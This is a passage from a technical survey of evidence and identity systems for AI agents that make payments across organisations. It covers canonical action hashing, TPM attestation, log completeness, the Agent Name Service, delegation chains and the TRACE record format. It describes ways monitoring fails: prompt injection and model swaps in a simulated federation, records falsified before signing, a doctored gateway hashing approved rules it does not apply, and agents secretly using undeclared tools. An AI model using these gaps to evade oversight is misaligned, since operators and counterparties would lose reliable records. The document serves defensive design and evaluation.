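Both entries are valid, because the format keeps each tool's arguments in their original structure and readers have to accept both ways of writing the time. But the entries have different hashes, so an auditor who matched records by hash would count two payments, and an approval tied to the first hash wouldn't cover the second entry.

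The usual remedy is a *canonical form*, one agreed way of writing data so that the same content always gives the same hash. Rules that sort the fields and fix how to write numbers and dates easily remove differences in spacing and order. Differences in units, such as when one tool counts in euros and another in cents, are harder to handle because somebody has to write and maintain a translation for every tool.

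Somebody also has to choose which details to hash. If the hash includes the time and the frameworks log the payment a second apart, the hashes differ again. If the hash omits the time, an accidental second payment of the same invoice gets the same hash as the first, and the auditor may miss it. A unique payment reference that the invoice agent creates and the payment agent passes on would solve both problems if neither framework drops it.

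### CAVA's canonical actions

Wang's system, Canonical Action Verification and Attestation (CAVA), converts a logged event *a* into

*C*(*a*) = (*v*, *r*, *e*, *o*, *k*, *S*, *τ*, *u*, *m*).

Here *v* is the version of the format, *r* the kind of software in which the agent acted, *e* the tool, *o* the operation, *k* the risk category, *S* the systems affected, *τ* whether the action is reversible, *u* the target and *m* some further metadata. CAVA writes selected fields in a fixed way and hashes them to get a fingerprint:

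*F*(*a*) = Hash(canon(*C*(*a*))).

Approvals and receipts then refer to the fingerprint instead of the original text. Wang's main example is "git push origin main", a command that publishes code. A programmer can run it inside another shell or add settings in front of it, which changes the text but not the effect. A rule that matches only the exact text would miss these versions, while one that matches "git push" anywhere would catch them but also block a harmless documentation search for those words.

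Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios expanded into 384 variants, covering shell commands, MCP-style tools, browser automation and traces from hosted agents. CAVA scored a perfect 1.0 on all nine measures. Matching the raw text scored zero on seven of them, and a rule based on the first words of a command scored zero on six.

These results are weaker than they look. Wang wrote both the software and the tests, and some of the tests were small. The test for recognising rewritten actions used only 12 variants, and the test for keeping different actions apart used only eight comparisons. The two simple rules have no receipts, so they could only score zero on the measures concerning receipts. Wang describes the figures as regression evidence for this set of examples, meaning a check that the software still does what its developer intended. Wang does not claim that they cover all the systems companies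 use.

CAVA's reference fields include the account that receives the invoice payment but not the amount. Unless the amount is in the metadata and the metadata is hashed, payments of €4,200 and €42,000 to the same timber yard have the same fingerprint, and approval of one would cover the other. If the hashed fields include *r* and *e*, however, the two agents' entries for the same payment get different fingerprints. A standard would need to specify which fields to hash for each type of action, including the amount, currency, account and reference for payments.

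Translation also gives power to whoever writes the translator. One of the threats Wang says CAVA should address is "parser capture", in which one vendor's translator becomes the only authority on what an action was. Yet the translators for production use belong to OSuite, a commercial product, and are not public. The bank could use open code to recompute the fingerprint from the canonical action, but it couldn't check that OSuite had translated the original tool call correctly.

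Version 1.18 of Dapr, an open-source runtime for distributed applications, has a verifiable execution feature that Wang describes as signed workflow history with execution attestation. Wang sees CAVA as a complement that would define exactly which action such a signature refers to.

### Binding a record to a machine

A canonical record still doesn't show what kind of machine produced it. Sokolov proposes binding records to attestation, using his own format, the *action evidence package*. It records who or what authorised the action (a person, a delegated credential or a policy system), along with the inputs, tool calls and outcome. Birkholz and colleagues' format has no place to record that approval.

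His emulated test, run on one workstation, had four steps.

1. During a simulated start-up, the emulated Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stored measurements in four registers, the last of which held the stand-in value for the model.
2. Sokolov created an artificial action record and computed the hash of its outcome.
3. He combined this hash with a fresh nonce and had the emulated TPM sign the result together with the register values. Such a signed statement is called a *quote*.
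4. A small program acting as the verifier checked the signature, the nonce and the outcome, then compared the registers with those of a known good state.

| Case | What Sokolov presented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | A good state with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| B | A different measurement in the model's register | Contested: the signature is valid, but the register doesn't match |
| C | The quote from case A, replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
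| Forgery | A false outcome with the quote from case A | Rejected before any verdict |

Sokolov's vocabulary also has three terms for authorisation: Authorised, Unauthorised and Indeterminate. Combined with the three platform verdicts, these give nine possible results, but he tested only three of them because the artificial record was authorised in every case. He considers "Authorised, Contested" the most revealing, since the record looks clean but the hardware contradicts it. However, "Contested" covers both the "warning" and "contraindicated" tiers of AR4SI, so a bank that saw only this word couldn't distinguish outdated firmware from a replaced model.

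Using an emulator is the first of his five caveats. The verifier also didn't check the chip maker's endorsements or produce results in the standard format. The action record was artificial, so it doesn't show how real agents behave. The match between his terms and AR4SI's tiers is provisional. Finally, he tested only one way of reaching each verdict, leaving out cases such as an expired token or a lapsed endorsement. The experiment's files are available on request, and he plans to publish them with a later study on real hardware.

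Attaching application data to a signed hardware report is an established technique. Intel's SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment, has a field for it. Sokolov claims novelty only for combining this technique with an action record.

The forgery case does not cover records that were false before signing, because the TPM signs whatever hash the software supplies. If the payment agent sent money to the fraudster but recorded the outcome as "€4,200 to the timber yard" before the TPM signed it, every check in case A would still pass.

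### An intact chain with a missing payment

Many logs protect their order with a *hash chain*. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

*hᵢ* = Hash(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*).

If somebody changes the third entry in a hash-chained log, its hash and all later ones change. Once an outsider has a copy of the latest hash, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. But if the recorder never received the third action, the chain runs from the second to the fourth, and every hash is correct. The chain therefore establishes that nobody has altered what the recorder captured (*integrity*), but not that the recorder captured everything that mattered (*completeness*).

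In *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*, Khare describes encountering this difference while developing AgentTrace, an open-source recorder for coding agents. AgentTrace can attach to an agent through a *hook*, which receives only the events that the host program sends, a proxy for MCP, which records the requests that pass through it, or a Python wrapper, which records calls to the function it surrounds. If the agent starts another program that connects directly to the internet, all three may miss the connection, and AgentTrace's check of the hash chain will still succeed.

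Khare therefore wants reports to show integrity and coverage separately. He also proposes labelling each important fact as observed, inferred, missing, truncated, redacted, reconstructed or unknown. For the invoice payment, "bank accepted the transfer" could mean that the recorder received the bank's reply, or only that the agent later wrote that the bank had accepted. The first is much better evidence, but an ordinary timeline might show both the same way. AgentTrace doesn't yet have an overall measure of this kind.

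In the IETF's *Agent Record* (2026), another Internet-Draft, witnesses independent of the log's operator check that each new state of an agent's log is consistent with the last, then sign it. Their signatures make the log hard to rewrite later, but a witness that sees only the log can't detect a payment that was never logged.

### Where to record

How much a recorder misses depends largely on where it sits.

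| Place | What it sees well | What it can miss | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Prompts, reasoning, the tool calls the agent requested | Programs the agent starts, and anything after tampering with the framework | The agent's operator |
| Tool gateway | Requests and replies that pass through it | Calls that go around it, and the agent's reasons | Whoever runs the gateway |
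| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | What an action means, and the contents of encrypted traffic | The operator or cloud company |
| Receiving service | The instruction as it arrived | Attempts that never arrived, and the agent's reasons | The counterparty |

The falsified transcripts from the Hugging Face intrusion show the risk of relying on the framework alone to record agent actions. A recorder in the operating system would have been more likely to capture the commands that actually ran, but it couldn't have recorded why the agents ran them.

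Two recorders help most when different parties control them, and the bank is already well placed to run one. When it receives a payment instruction, it could return a signed receipt with a hash of the instruction in canonical form, the time, and a running number for that customer's payment credential. Suppose the furniture maker's October record lists 36 payments, but the bank's receipts for the month run from 1 to 37. An auditor would know a payment was missing from the record and could match the hashes to find which one. The furniture maker couldn't hide the gap by deleting its copy of the receipt, because the bank would have another. An auditor could also look for recorded payments without receipts, which may never have reached the bank.

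Receipts also have limits. The agent might have used a second credential or another bank, and then the numbers would show no gap. Some actions have no counterparty to issue a receipt. If the agent read a confidential supplier file and did nothing with it, only a recorder on the furniture maker's side could have logged it. A receipt also shows only what the bank received, so the bank would issue one for the fraudster's payment too.

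### Keeping records without exposing everything

Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, a period they chose after comparing the logging duties in laws and industry rules. A company has to protect a record's contents for as long as it keeps the record. Tool calls may contain passwords, and reasoning entries may contain guesses about somebody's health or political opinions. Token counts can also hint at what people discussed, and the unprotected header shows the vendor and the time of the session even when the record is encrypted. Two companies that receive the same record can recognise it by its signature.

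As a precaution, AgentTrace tries to remove secrets before storing a record by looking for field names and patterns typical of passwords and access keys. Khare acknowledges that it sometimes removes harmless text, misses secrets in unfamiliar formats and can't clean data written before the feature was on.

Removing something after signing is harder, because the signature covers the whole record and fails if any of it changes. An IETF proposal would carry the records inside vCon, a conversation storage format with its own rules for redaction and for the legal basis of holding the data. According to slides for the IETF's 126th meeting, the goal is to remove a single reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace. The company could have the shortened version signed again, but the bank would then have to trust whoever shortened it.

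*Selective disclosure* avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry separately with a random number called a *salt*, then signs the list of hashes. The furniture maker can later give the bank the payment entry, its salt and the signed list. The bank hashes the entry with its salt and checks that the result is in the list, without reading the other entries. If the entries were hashed without salts, the bank could guess the contents of another short entry, such as an amount, and test each guess against the hashes.

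The same method helps with deletion. If the furniture maker erases an entry and its salt, the hash still shows that an entry existed at that point. Birkholz and colleagues similarly recommend keeping cryptographic commitments after deleting personal data.

The furniture maker could abuse this by showing the bank the payment and the matching purchase order but withholding the entry in which the agent noticed that the supplier's account number had changed. The bank would see that the list contained other hashes but not which of them mattered. In a dispute, an independent auditor should therefore be able to read every surviving entry, but if the model's provider has encrypted the reasoning, the auditor can't read it without the provider's help. Birkholz and colleagues want a log of who reads such records and why.

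## Agent Name Service and identity between organisations

An action record is of little use to the bank if the bank can't tell whose agent it describes. The furniture maker can rely on a list of names and keys inside its own systems, but the bank has no such list and also receives requests from many other companies' agents. The Agent Name Service (ANS) gives agents names that an outsider can check, using the domain names and certificates that websites already rely on. The Linux Foundation took on ANS as a project on 10 November 2026.

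*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) first proposed a directory of agents that would work with any communication protocol. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) cut agent names from six parts to three and added a transparency log. Their Internet-Draft expired on 15 October 2026. The specification now consists of seven documents maintained by a steering committee at the Linux Foundation.

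### How an agent gets its name

If the furniture maker runs its invoice agent at invoices.furniture.example, the first release would be named ans://v1.0.0.invoices.furniture.example. The name consists of a fixed prefix, a version number and the domain. In the April draft, registration works as follows.

1. The furniture maker sends a *registration authority* the domain, the version number, the address at which the agent takes requests, and a certificate request containing the agent's public key.
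2. The authority sets a challenge that only somebody who controls the domain can meet, such as adding a given value to its entries in DNS, the internet's address book.
3. The agent receives two certificates. One is the ordinary kind that websites use and covers the domain. The other, the *identity certificate*, ties the agent's key to the full name, including the version. It has to come from a private certificate authority because public ones can't issue certificates for ans:// names.
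4. The furniture maker publishes DNS records that the authority has prepared. According to It's FOSS, a Linux news site, the main ones follow the format of a separate project, DNS-AID, and ANS adds one that points to the agent's entry in the log.
5. The authority signs a record of the registration and sends it to the log.

Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new identity certificate, while the domain and its website certificate stay the same. Updating by hand would be tedious, since even a one-line fix would require a new key, a new domain check and new DNS records. Courtney and colleagues describe a software kit that automates these steps with one command.

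### One payment from a valid agent and one from a revoked agent

When the invoice agent asks the bank to pay €4,200, the bank could proceed like this.

1. It reads the ANS name in the identity certificate and follows the certificate's signature up to the private authority's root key, which the bank must already have installed.
2. It has the agent sign a fresh nonce. Somebody who had copied the certificate but not the private key would fail here.
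3. It follows the DNS record to the log and retrieves the registration, with proof that the log contains it.
4. It confirms that nobody has revoked the registration since.
5. It applies its own rules, such as whether this domain belongs to the customer whose account will pay and whether the amount is within the customer's limit.

The bank doesn't need an agreement with the registration authority, and the log has to answer such queries without a login. ANS also lets a receiver skip the log. Courtney and colleagues define three levels of checking, and only the highest, Gold, includes a log query.

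If the furniture maker lets the domain lapse and a stranger buys it, the authority may find out in several ways. It repeats the domain check at every renewal and version change, and it would notice a different operator registering an agent at the same address. A separate monitoring service also checks the public record of who owns the domain, but it can only report what it finds. Once the authority detects the change, it must revoke the old registration and log the revocation.

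The old agent may still be running on a forgotten server, or a thief may have its key. Either could send a payment instruction with an unexpired certificate and a correctly signed nonce. A bank might pay if it stopped after step 2, but if it completed step 4 it would see the revocation and refuse.

Saved answers are risky for the same reason. An agent can attach a receipt from the log so others can check its registration offline. The receipt stays valid after a revocation because the original entry remains in the log, so the bank should look up the agent's current status before a large payment.

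The revocation rule benefits whoever currently controls the domain. If an attacker hijacked the furniture maker's domain for an afternoon and registered an agent as a different operator, the authority would have to revoke the genuine agent. The log would preserve the evidence, but in the meantime only the attacker's agent would pass verification.

### What a valid name leaves open

Courtney and colleagues open with an example in which a company's agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier's agent. An attacker has set up a look-alike domain with a valid website certificate. Both the certificate and basic ANS registration prove only that someone controls a domain, so the attacker could register an agent at the look-alike address and pass every check. The paying company has to know the supplier's real domain already or require one of the optional extras, such as a certificate that names a verified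 organisation or a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies.

Their other example is a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires a new version for this, but relies on the supplier to declare the change. The registration authority never examines the agent's code. The monitoring service compares the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, but has no access to the model or prompt. If the furniture maker replaced the invoice agent's model or rewrote its prompt without registering a new version, the bank's five steps would give the same results as before. The certificate ties a name to a key, and the key produces valid signatures whichever model wrote the message. Even an honest operator could fail to declare a change if the company hosting its model changed the model without notice.

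When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the project in June, it said the framework would let people verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remained unchanged. The April draft has a narrower scope. Its registration authority verifies only who an agent is, and leaves audits and records of past conduct to other organisations, which may combine them into trust scores. The receiving service decides what the agent may do and has to build the ANS check into its own systems.

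### Who controls ANS

A five-seat steering committee oversees the project. According to It's FOSS, three people from GoDaddy hold seats, along with Ken Huang of DistributedApps.ai and Michael Kantor of Hashgraph Online. The first election must take place within 12 months. After that, no company may hold half or more of the seats, so the limit on a committee of five would be two.

GoDaddy is the world's largest seller of domain names, and ANS gives companies a new use for them. However, a company can put many agents on subdomains of a domain it already owns. GoDaddy also runs its own ANS registry and gives each registered agent an "ANS-verified" badge, which it says helps users tell vetted agents from potentially malicious ones. A basic registration can't support that claim, because a fraudster can own a domain.

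If the committee decides by simple majority, GoDaddy can determine the next version's content alone until the election, so ANS doesn't yet have neutral governance. The other protections are better. Under the charter, meetings should be open to the public, and the existing code libraries have a permissive licence. Under the draft, any organisation can also run a registration authority or a log, so a bank that distrusted GoDaddy's registry could in principle accept registrations only from others.

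Eleven organisations support the project, including Cloudflare, Salesforce and DigiCert, but there is little sign of use so far. The Linux Foundation cites AGNTCY, another of its projects, whose agent directory can check ANS identities, and a search tool called ANS Finder. ANS Finder has passed conformance tests for a different specification, on discovering agents, but these don't show that two independent ANS verifiers would agree about the same agent.

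### Workload identity with SPIFFE and WIMSE

An ANS name doesn't distinguish between copies of the invoice agent running at the same time. Distinguishing them is the purpose of workload identity, for which SPIFFE is an open standard. Its identity service checks properties of the process requesting a credential, then issues a short-lived one. WIMSE, an IETF working group, is drafting formats for workload credentials and for the tokens a program uses to prove that it holds the matching key.

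| | ANS | SPIFFE and WIMSE |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | One version of an agent at a public domain | One running program |
| Who vouches for it | A registration authority that has checked the domain | An identity service, usually the operator's own, that has checked the process |
| Who can check it | Anyone who accepts the authority's root key | Anyone who accepts the identity service's key |
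| How long it lasts | Until a new version, expiry or revocation | A short time |
| What it leaves out | The model, the prompt and the agent's permissions | The same |

Otsuka and colleagues compared ten standards, regulations and guidelines for agent identity and rated only WIMSE/SPIFFE as ready for production. That rating is generous to WIMSE, whose formats were still Internet-Drafts in 2026. They also point out that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". A process that the furniture maker started can load a different prompt a minute later and still authenticate as the same process.

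The two kinds of identity work well together. The bank could check the ANS name, while the furniture maker logged which workload sent each payment. If an attacker took over one machine, the furniture maker could withdraw that copy's credential and keep the others running.

### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, a November 2026 paper by Nguyen and Husain, aims in part to check an agent's model and prompt across company boundaries. Their design has five parts, which they call planes, and puts a monitor outside the agent, where the agent's model can't influence it.

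- *Identity* checks that the caller signed the request with its own key.
- *Trust* checks the caller's certificate. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which may vouch only for that organisation's agents.
- *Attestation* checks that the agent's model, tools and prompt are the approved ones.
- *Policy* checks every tool call against fixed rules. For example, one organisation's request may read another's records but not change them.
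- *Accountability* keeps a signed, hash-chained log.

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight universities, each with agents for tasks such as admissions and financial aid. They ran 14 attacks on agents powered by five models, trying each of five wordings three times per model, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five models judged by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped. The baseline had no monitor, so an attack failed only if the agent's own model refused or mishandled it. They then switched on the first four planes one at a time.

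| Category of attack | Attacks | Stopped at baseline | Stopped with four planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller without credentials | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Invalid or misused certificate | 3 | 53–75% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| Changed model, tool or system prompt | 3 | 0–79% | 100% |
| Repeated or unauthorised action | 2 | 15% | 71–75% |
| Prompt injection, collusion or compromised agent | 3 | 31–51% | 32–67% |
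| Malicious insider | 1 | 96% | 81% |

On average, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the monitor (92%) as without it (91%), and the checks took about 174 millionths of a second per request.

The trials in which an agent's model was replaced are the best evidence that a valid identity isn't enough. At baseline, nothing stopped the replacement in any trial, and the identity and certificate checks made no difference because the agent kept its key and certificate. The replacement model did the job, so it had nothing to refuse. Comparing the model with the approved one caught the change every time.

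The overall average is less informative. Eight of the 14 attacks reached 100%, as expected when a program compares a certificate or a hash with the correct one, and including more attacks of that kind would have raised the average. For three attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only the baseline and the decisive plane and inferred the other results. On the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the average rose from 40% to 80%. They treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise when no plane targeted the attack. This includes the apparent decline against insiders and most of the gain against compromised agents.

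The baseline is also weak because it had no protection at all, and the experiment included no competing security product. During the baseline and Identity runs, three of the five models returned some empty replies or hit usage limits, and the judges may have scored those trials anyway. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test. All five agents used small or ageing models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Two models never stopped the prompt injection, while another stopped it 93% of the time, so a current model could have a very different baseline.

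For the bank, the most important limit is that the single-process simulation never tested a signed report from another organisation's agent. Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which the caller's certificate authority writes the approved configuration into an identity token in a WIMSE format. The caller then sends a signed report of its current configuration as an Entity Attestation Token, and the receiver compares the two. The results in the table don't come from this package. The caller's own machine produces the report, so a dishonest furniture maker could falsify it. Hardware attestation would make the report much harder to fake, but ATI doesn't yet include it.

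### Two agents that check each other

ANS lets the bank check the agent, but the agent may also need to check the bank, because an impostor posing as the bank could collect the agent's invoices. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a protocol for two-way checks. Each agent gets an identity card that names its developer, its code package, its operator and the setting in which it runs. A Global Agent Registry signs the card. A component called a kernel holds the agent's private key, so the agent can request a signature but cannot see the key.

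They call the exchange "mutual attestation", though it is narrower than the remote attestation used for chips. Each side proves that it holds the key on its card. The registry checks the hash of the code when it issues the card, but the exchange does not measure the code that is running now. Zou and colleagues describe three arrangements.

- If both agents run on the same machine, one kernel checks both of them without using the network.
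- A trusted service can pass messages between two machines and issue the session tokens, while each agent's kernel keeps its own key. This resembles the way people log in to many websites through one account.
- The two kernels can deal with each other directly. This avoids the service but is slower, because each side has to query the registry separately.

A bank would probably prefer the direct arrangement with the furniture maker, since neither has a reason to trust a service the other picked. Zou and colleagues say the direct arrangement needs no trusted intermediary, but both sides still rely on the registry. Their security analysis assumes that nobody has stolen the registry's root key and that the registry checks developers and operators accurately. A registry that issued a false card would defeat all three arrangements.

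ANS's registration authority could fail in a similar way, but its public log would at least contain evidence of a false registration. ATI avoids a central registry by having organisations exchange keys in pairs. If every organisation deals with all the others, eight universities need 28 exchanges, which is manageable, but a thousand companies would need 499,500.

*InterSAGE* is a position paper and reports no experiments. The exchange, as written, also has two weaknesses. First, each kernel signs a nonce it made itself instead of the one it received, so an attacker could record a reply and resend it later unless the other side had a separate way to tell how old it was. Second, the two sides derive a "shared secret" by hashing the nonces and signatures they have just sent each other, so an eavesdropper could derive it too unless something else encrypted the connection. Both faults are easy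 to repair, but they show why a security protocol needs independent review before anyone relies on it.

### Passing on a payment limit

The furniture maker's invoice agent may hand the payment to a separate payment agent. The bank then needs to know that the payment agent has no more authority than the invoice agent gave it, and that the invoice agent had that much authority to give. A chain of signed grants can show both.

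1. The furniture maker signs a grant that names the invoice agent's public key and allows payments of up to €5,000 each to approved suppliers until Friday.
2. The invoice agent signs a narrower grant that names the payment agent's public key and allows one payment of up to €4,200 to the timber yard today.
3. The payment agent signs the payment instruction and sends it to the bank with both grants.
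4. The bank checks that the furniture maker signed the first grant and that each later signature matches the key named in the grant before it. It also checks that the second grant allows nothing that the first one doesn't.

If the invoice agent tried to pass on a limit of €6,000, its signature would be valid, but the grant would fail the check against the €5,000 limit. Zou and colleagues apply this rule to all permissions. They also stop a grant from outlasting the one it came from, limit the length of the chain, and cancel every later grant when somebody revokes an earlier one.

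The rule works less well for totals. Suppose the €5,000 were a budget for the whole month, and the invoice agent authorised two payment agents to spend €4,000 each. Each limit is below €5,000, so both chains pass, but together the agents could spend €8,000. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the bank can do this only for payments that go through it.

*InterSAGE* also forbids grants that cross from one customer's environment into another's. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the furniture maker couldn't use the paper's delegation method to give authority to an outside accounting firm's agent. The two agents would instead have to negotiate a session in which they could do only what both cards already allowed.

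Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of delegation with several links. OAuth, the usual method for letting one program act on a user's behalf, works well for a single link. ATI doesn't provide a way to check longer chains, because its simulated monitor could observe every agent and so didn't need grants.

Signed payment mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent, apply the same idea to purchases by recording what the payer has authorised. A mandate would help the bank show that the furniture maker had approved a payment. Zou and colleagues describe AP2 as a recent open specification for how agents pay, and see *InterSAGE* as a complement that would identify the parties and their authority.

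### Testing an agent against its own description

Agents that use the A2A protocol publish an *agent card*, which describes what they can do. Other agents use these cards to decide where to send work, and usually nobody checks that the descriptions are true. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that tests whether an agent behaves as its card describes but does not verify the agent's identity.

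AgentTrust reads the card and writes three kinds of test request. For an invoice agent, an in-scope request might be to pay a supplier's invoice, and a clearly out-of-scope one might be to book a flight. The third kind is a near miss, such as a request to predict next year's timber prices. Red Hat found that violations cluster around near misses, where a request shares vocabulary with the agent's real task.

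An AI model scores each written reply from 0 to 1. If the tester can access the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. It can then catch an agent that secretly uses an undeclared tool before politely refusing a request, and it reduces that agent's whole score to zero. It also catches agents that answer from memory when they should have looked something up, and agents that use a permitted tool for a request they should have refused. The bank, as an outsider, would normally see only the replies and miss the secret tool use.

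Red Hat gives examples of each violation but no detection rates. AgentTrust handles only single requests and replies, so it would miss an agent that drifted out of scope over a long conversation. It also works less well on agents with dozens of tools, because the test requests may not trigger all the legitimate ones. The scoring model may miss the same errors as the tested agent. Red Hat doesn't offer AgentTrust as a supported product.

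A good score also depends on the commitments in the card. If the only commitment is that the agent pays supplier invoices, the agent can pay one to a new, unconfirmed account number without breaking it.

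## The TRACE evidence record

The bank might now hold a chip's report on a machine, a log of tool calls and a certificate naming the agent, all in different formats. *TRACE* (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for combining such evidence in one signed record. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, introduced TRACE on 23 June 2026 with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research organisation in Abu Dhabi. OPAQUE later cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an argument for TRACE.

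OPAQUE (2026) argues that without an open standard, each vendor will produce its own kind of record, and nobody will be able to compare the records. TRACE reuses existing standards where possible. A TRACE record is an Entity Attestation Token (EAT) with added fields for the policy in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent called.

AgenTrust, an open-source project not to be confused with Red Hat's AgentTrust, publishes the specification and *cMCP* (Confidential MCP), a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and produces TRACE records. The gateway checks each tool call against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it, and logs the decision. A company can run the gateway in a TEE, where neither the agent nor the machine's administrator should be able to alter it.

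TRACE and cMCP are developer previews, and either may change before version 1.0. TRACE began at version 0.1. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the gateway was labelling its records as version 0.2 by October 2026.

### A sample record, field by field

AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* includes a sample record for a payments agent.

| Field | What the sample contains | Who stands behind it |
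|---|---|---|
| Subject | A SPIFFE name for the running agent | The operator's identity service asserts it |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, a version and a hash of the weights | The operator asserts it, unless the model runs in the TEE |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP, a measurement and a web address | The hardware measures it |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, a version and the mode "enforce" | The gateway computes the hash and the hardware signs it |
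| Data class | "confidential" | The operator asserts it |
| Tool transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | The gateway records it |
| Build provenance | SLSA level 2, the build service and a hash | The build service, once somebody has checked its signed statement |
| Appraisal | "affirming", with addresses for the verifier and its policy | A verifier judges it |
| Transparency entry | An address in AgenTrust's registry | The log's operator |
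| Key | The public key for checking signatures | The hardware, if the chip's report covers the key |

Only the runtime measurement comes directly from the hardware. AMD's processor hashes the virtual machine at launch. The gateway produces the policy hash itself from its code, rules and configuration, and writes it to a part of the chip's report that software can fill with any data. AMD's signature covers that part, but the chip doesn't check the rules. A doctored gateway could submit the hash of the approved rules while applying different ones. The runtime measurement would reveal this only if it covered the gateway's code, but it may cover only the firmware and operating system that start first.

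In June, this hash covered only the rules, according to the documentation in *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*. Adding the configuration was an improvement, because it determines whether the rules have any effect. The gateway blocks a forbidden call in "enforcing" mode, logs the violation but lets the call through in "advisory" mode, and neither blocks nor logs in "silent" mode. A record can therefore contain the hash of a good policy that blocked nothing, so the bank has to check the mode as well.

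The sample's model field is odd because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, so the furniture maker couldn't compute their hash. cMCP couldn't compute it either, because it handles tool calls and has no access to the model. Unless Anthropic supplied a signed hash, the operator would have typed in the value.

The tool transcript is more useful, though terse. Anyone who obtains the full log can check it against the hash. Version 0.2 adds an entry for each call that gives the tool's name, the data class and the gateway's decision. The entry omits the amount and account number, which protects the furniture maker's privacy, but the bank would learn only that the gateway had allowed a call to the payment tool.

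The "affirming" verdict also needs evidence from outside the record. The sample includes the verifier's address but not its signature. In cMCP, the key that signs the record belongs to the machine being verified, so a compromised machine could sign a false "affirming" verdict about itself. The bank should ask for the verifier's own signed result.

The sample's dates don't match either. Its issue time, given in seconds since 1970, converts to 23 June 2025, but the address of its log entry contains the date 23 June 2026. The mismatch is harmless in a sample, but a verifier should reject a real record that has it.

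### SLSA and SCITT

The build provenance and transparency fields come from two efforts to secure software supply chains.

*SLSA* (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how a program was built. Its main document, the *provenance*, lists the source code, the build service and the hash of the finished program. At level 1 the provenance only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it, and at level 3 the service must also protect the signing key from the build. If an engineer at the furniture maker compiled a doctored gateway on a laptop, it would have no signed provenance from the official build service. But a gateway built from official source code that contained a bug would still have valid provenance.

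The sample contains a level, the name of a build service and a hash, all of which the bank would have to compare with the signed provenance. cMCP doesn't have this evidence for itself yet. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), written by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, lists build provenance for the gateway as future work. The TRACE package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, does come with a signed statement of which code repository and release process published it.

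The IETF's *SCITT* (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) work produced the architecture for transparency logs issued in June 2026. The operator of a log checks that a signed statement meets the log's admission rules before adding it, then returns a receipt that the bank could check offline.

TRACE's sample has a web address instead of a receipt, so the bank would have to contact AgenTrust's registry, which could then identify which record the bank was checking. In late July, according to Siddique, the project was still working on entering cMCP's records in a log.

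### The same agent on two clouds

Suppose the furniture maker runs one copy of cMCP on AMD processors in Microsoft's Azure cloud and another on Intel processors in Google's. Siddique reports that the project has tested its verifier on a genuine AMD SEV-SNP report from Azure and a genuine Intel TDX quote from a Google C3 machine. The bank receives one record from each copy and checks them as follows.

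1. It reads the profile name to find out which version of TRACE applies, then checks the record's signature with the key in the record. So far it knows only that the holder of that key signed the record.
2. It obtains the chip's signed report, which the sample record doesn't include. It checks the Azure report with certificates from AMD and the Google one with certificates from Intel.
3. It confirms that the chip's report covers the key from step 1. Otherwise somebody could attach a genuine report from one machine to a record signed on another.
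4. It compares the launch measurement with a reference value. The two clouds need different values even for identical copies of cMCP, because their firmware and machine images differ.
5. It compares the policy hash with the approved one. This should be the same on both clouds.
6. It asks for the tool log and recomputes the transcript's hash and count.

Both records could pass and still depend on different companies. According to the guide *attestation ceiling*, a TDX machine on Google's cloud uses the chip's signing interface directly, while on Azure, software that Microsoft controls sits between the customer's virtual machine and that interface. The guide classes both kinds of evidence as silicon-rooted, but the bank has to trust Microsoft's software for the Azure record. This would matter if the bank refused evidence that passes through a cloud company's software. The guide ranks Amazon's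 Nitro Enclaves lower than both because their root of trust belongs to Amazon, not a chip maker.

The word "affirming" comes from the IETF's AR4SI draft, which notes that relying parties need not treat all kinds of TEE as equivalent. But a bank that read only the verdict would see "affirming" in both records. The sample's platform field identifies the chip technology but not the cloud.

The Google copy could also end up with weaker evidence by accident. cMCP's automatic setting checks for a TPM, including the virtual TPMs that clouds provide, before TDX. On a machine with both, it would pick the TPM, which AgenTrust rates as "medium" assurance, compared with "high" for TDX. Siddique says the project had not yet tested the TPM path on real hardware in the same way. An operator who wants TDX evidence would need to select it manually.

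### Does the bank need to call back?

AgenTrust describes every field as independently verifiable and maintains that checking a record requires no callback to its issuer. Once the bank has the right keys and expected values, it can indeed check the signatures and hashes on its own computers. This would be valuable in a dispute years later, when the furniture maker might no longer exist. But the bank has to get quite a lot from outside the record first:

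- the chip's report, the chip maker's certificates and its current security advisories
- the launch measurement that a genuine machine should produce
- the hash of the approved policy, and its text if the bank wants to judge it
- the full tool log
- the verifier's public key and signed result
- the signed SLSA provenance
- the log's receipt and public key

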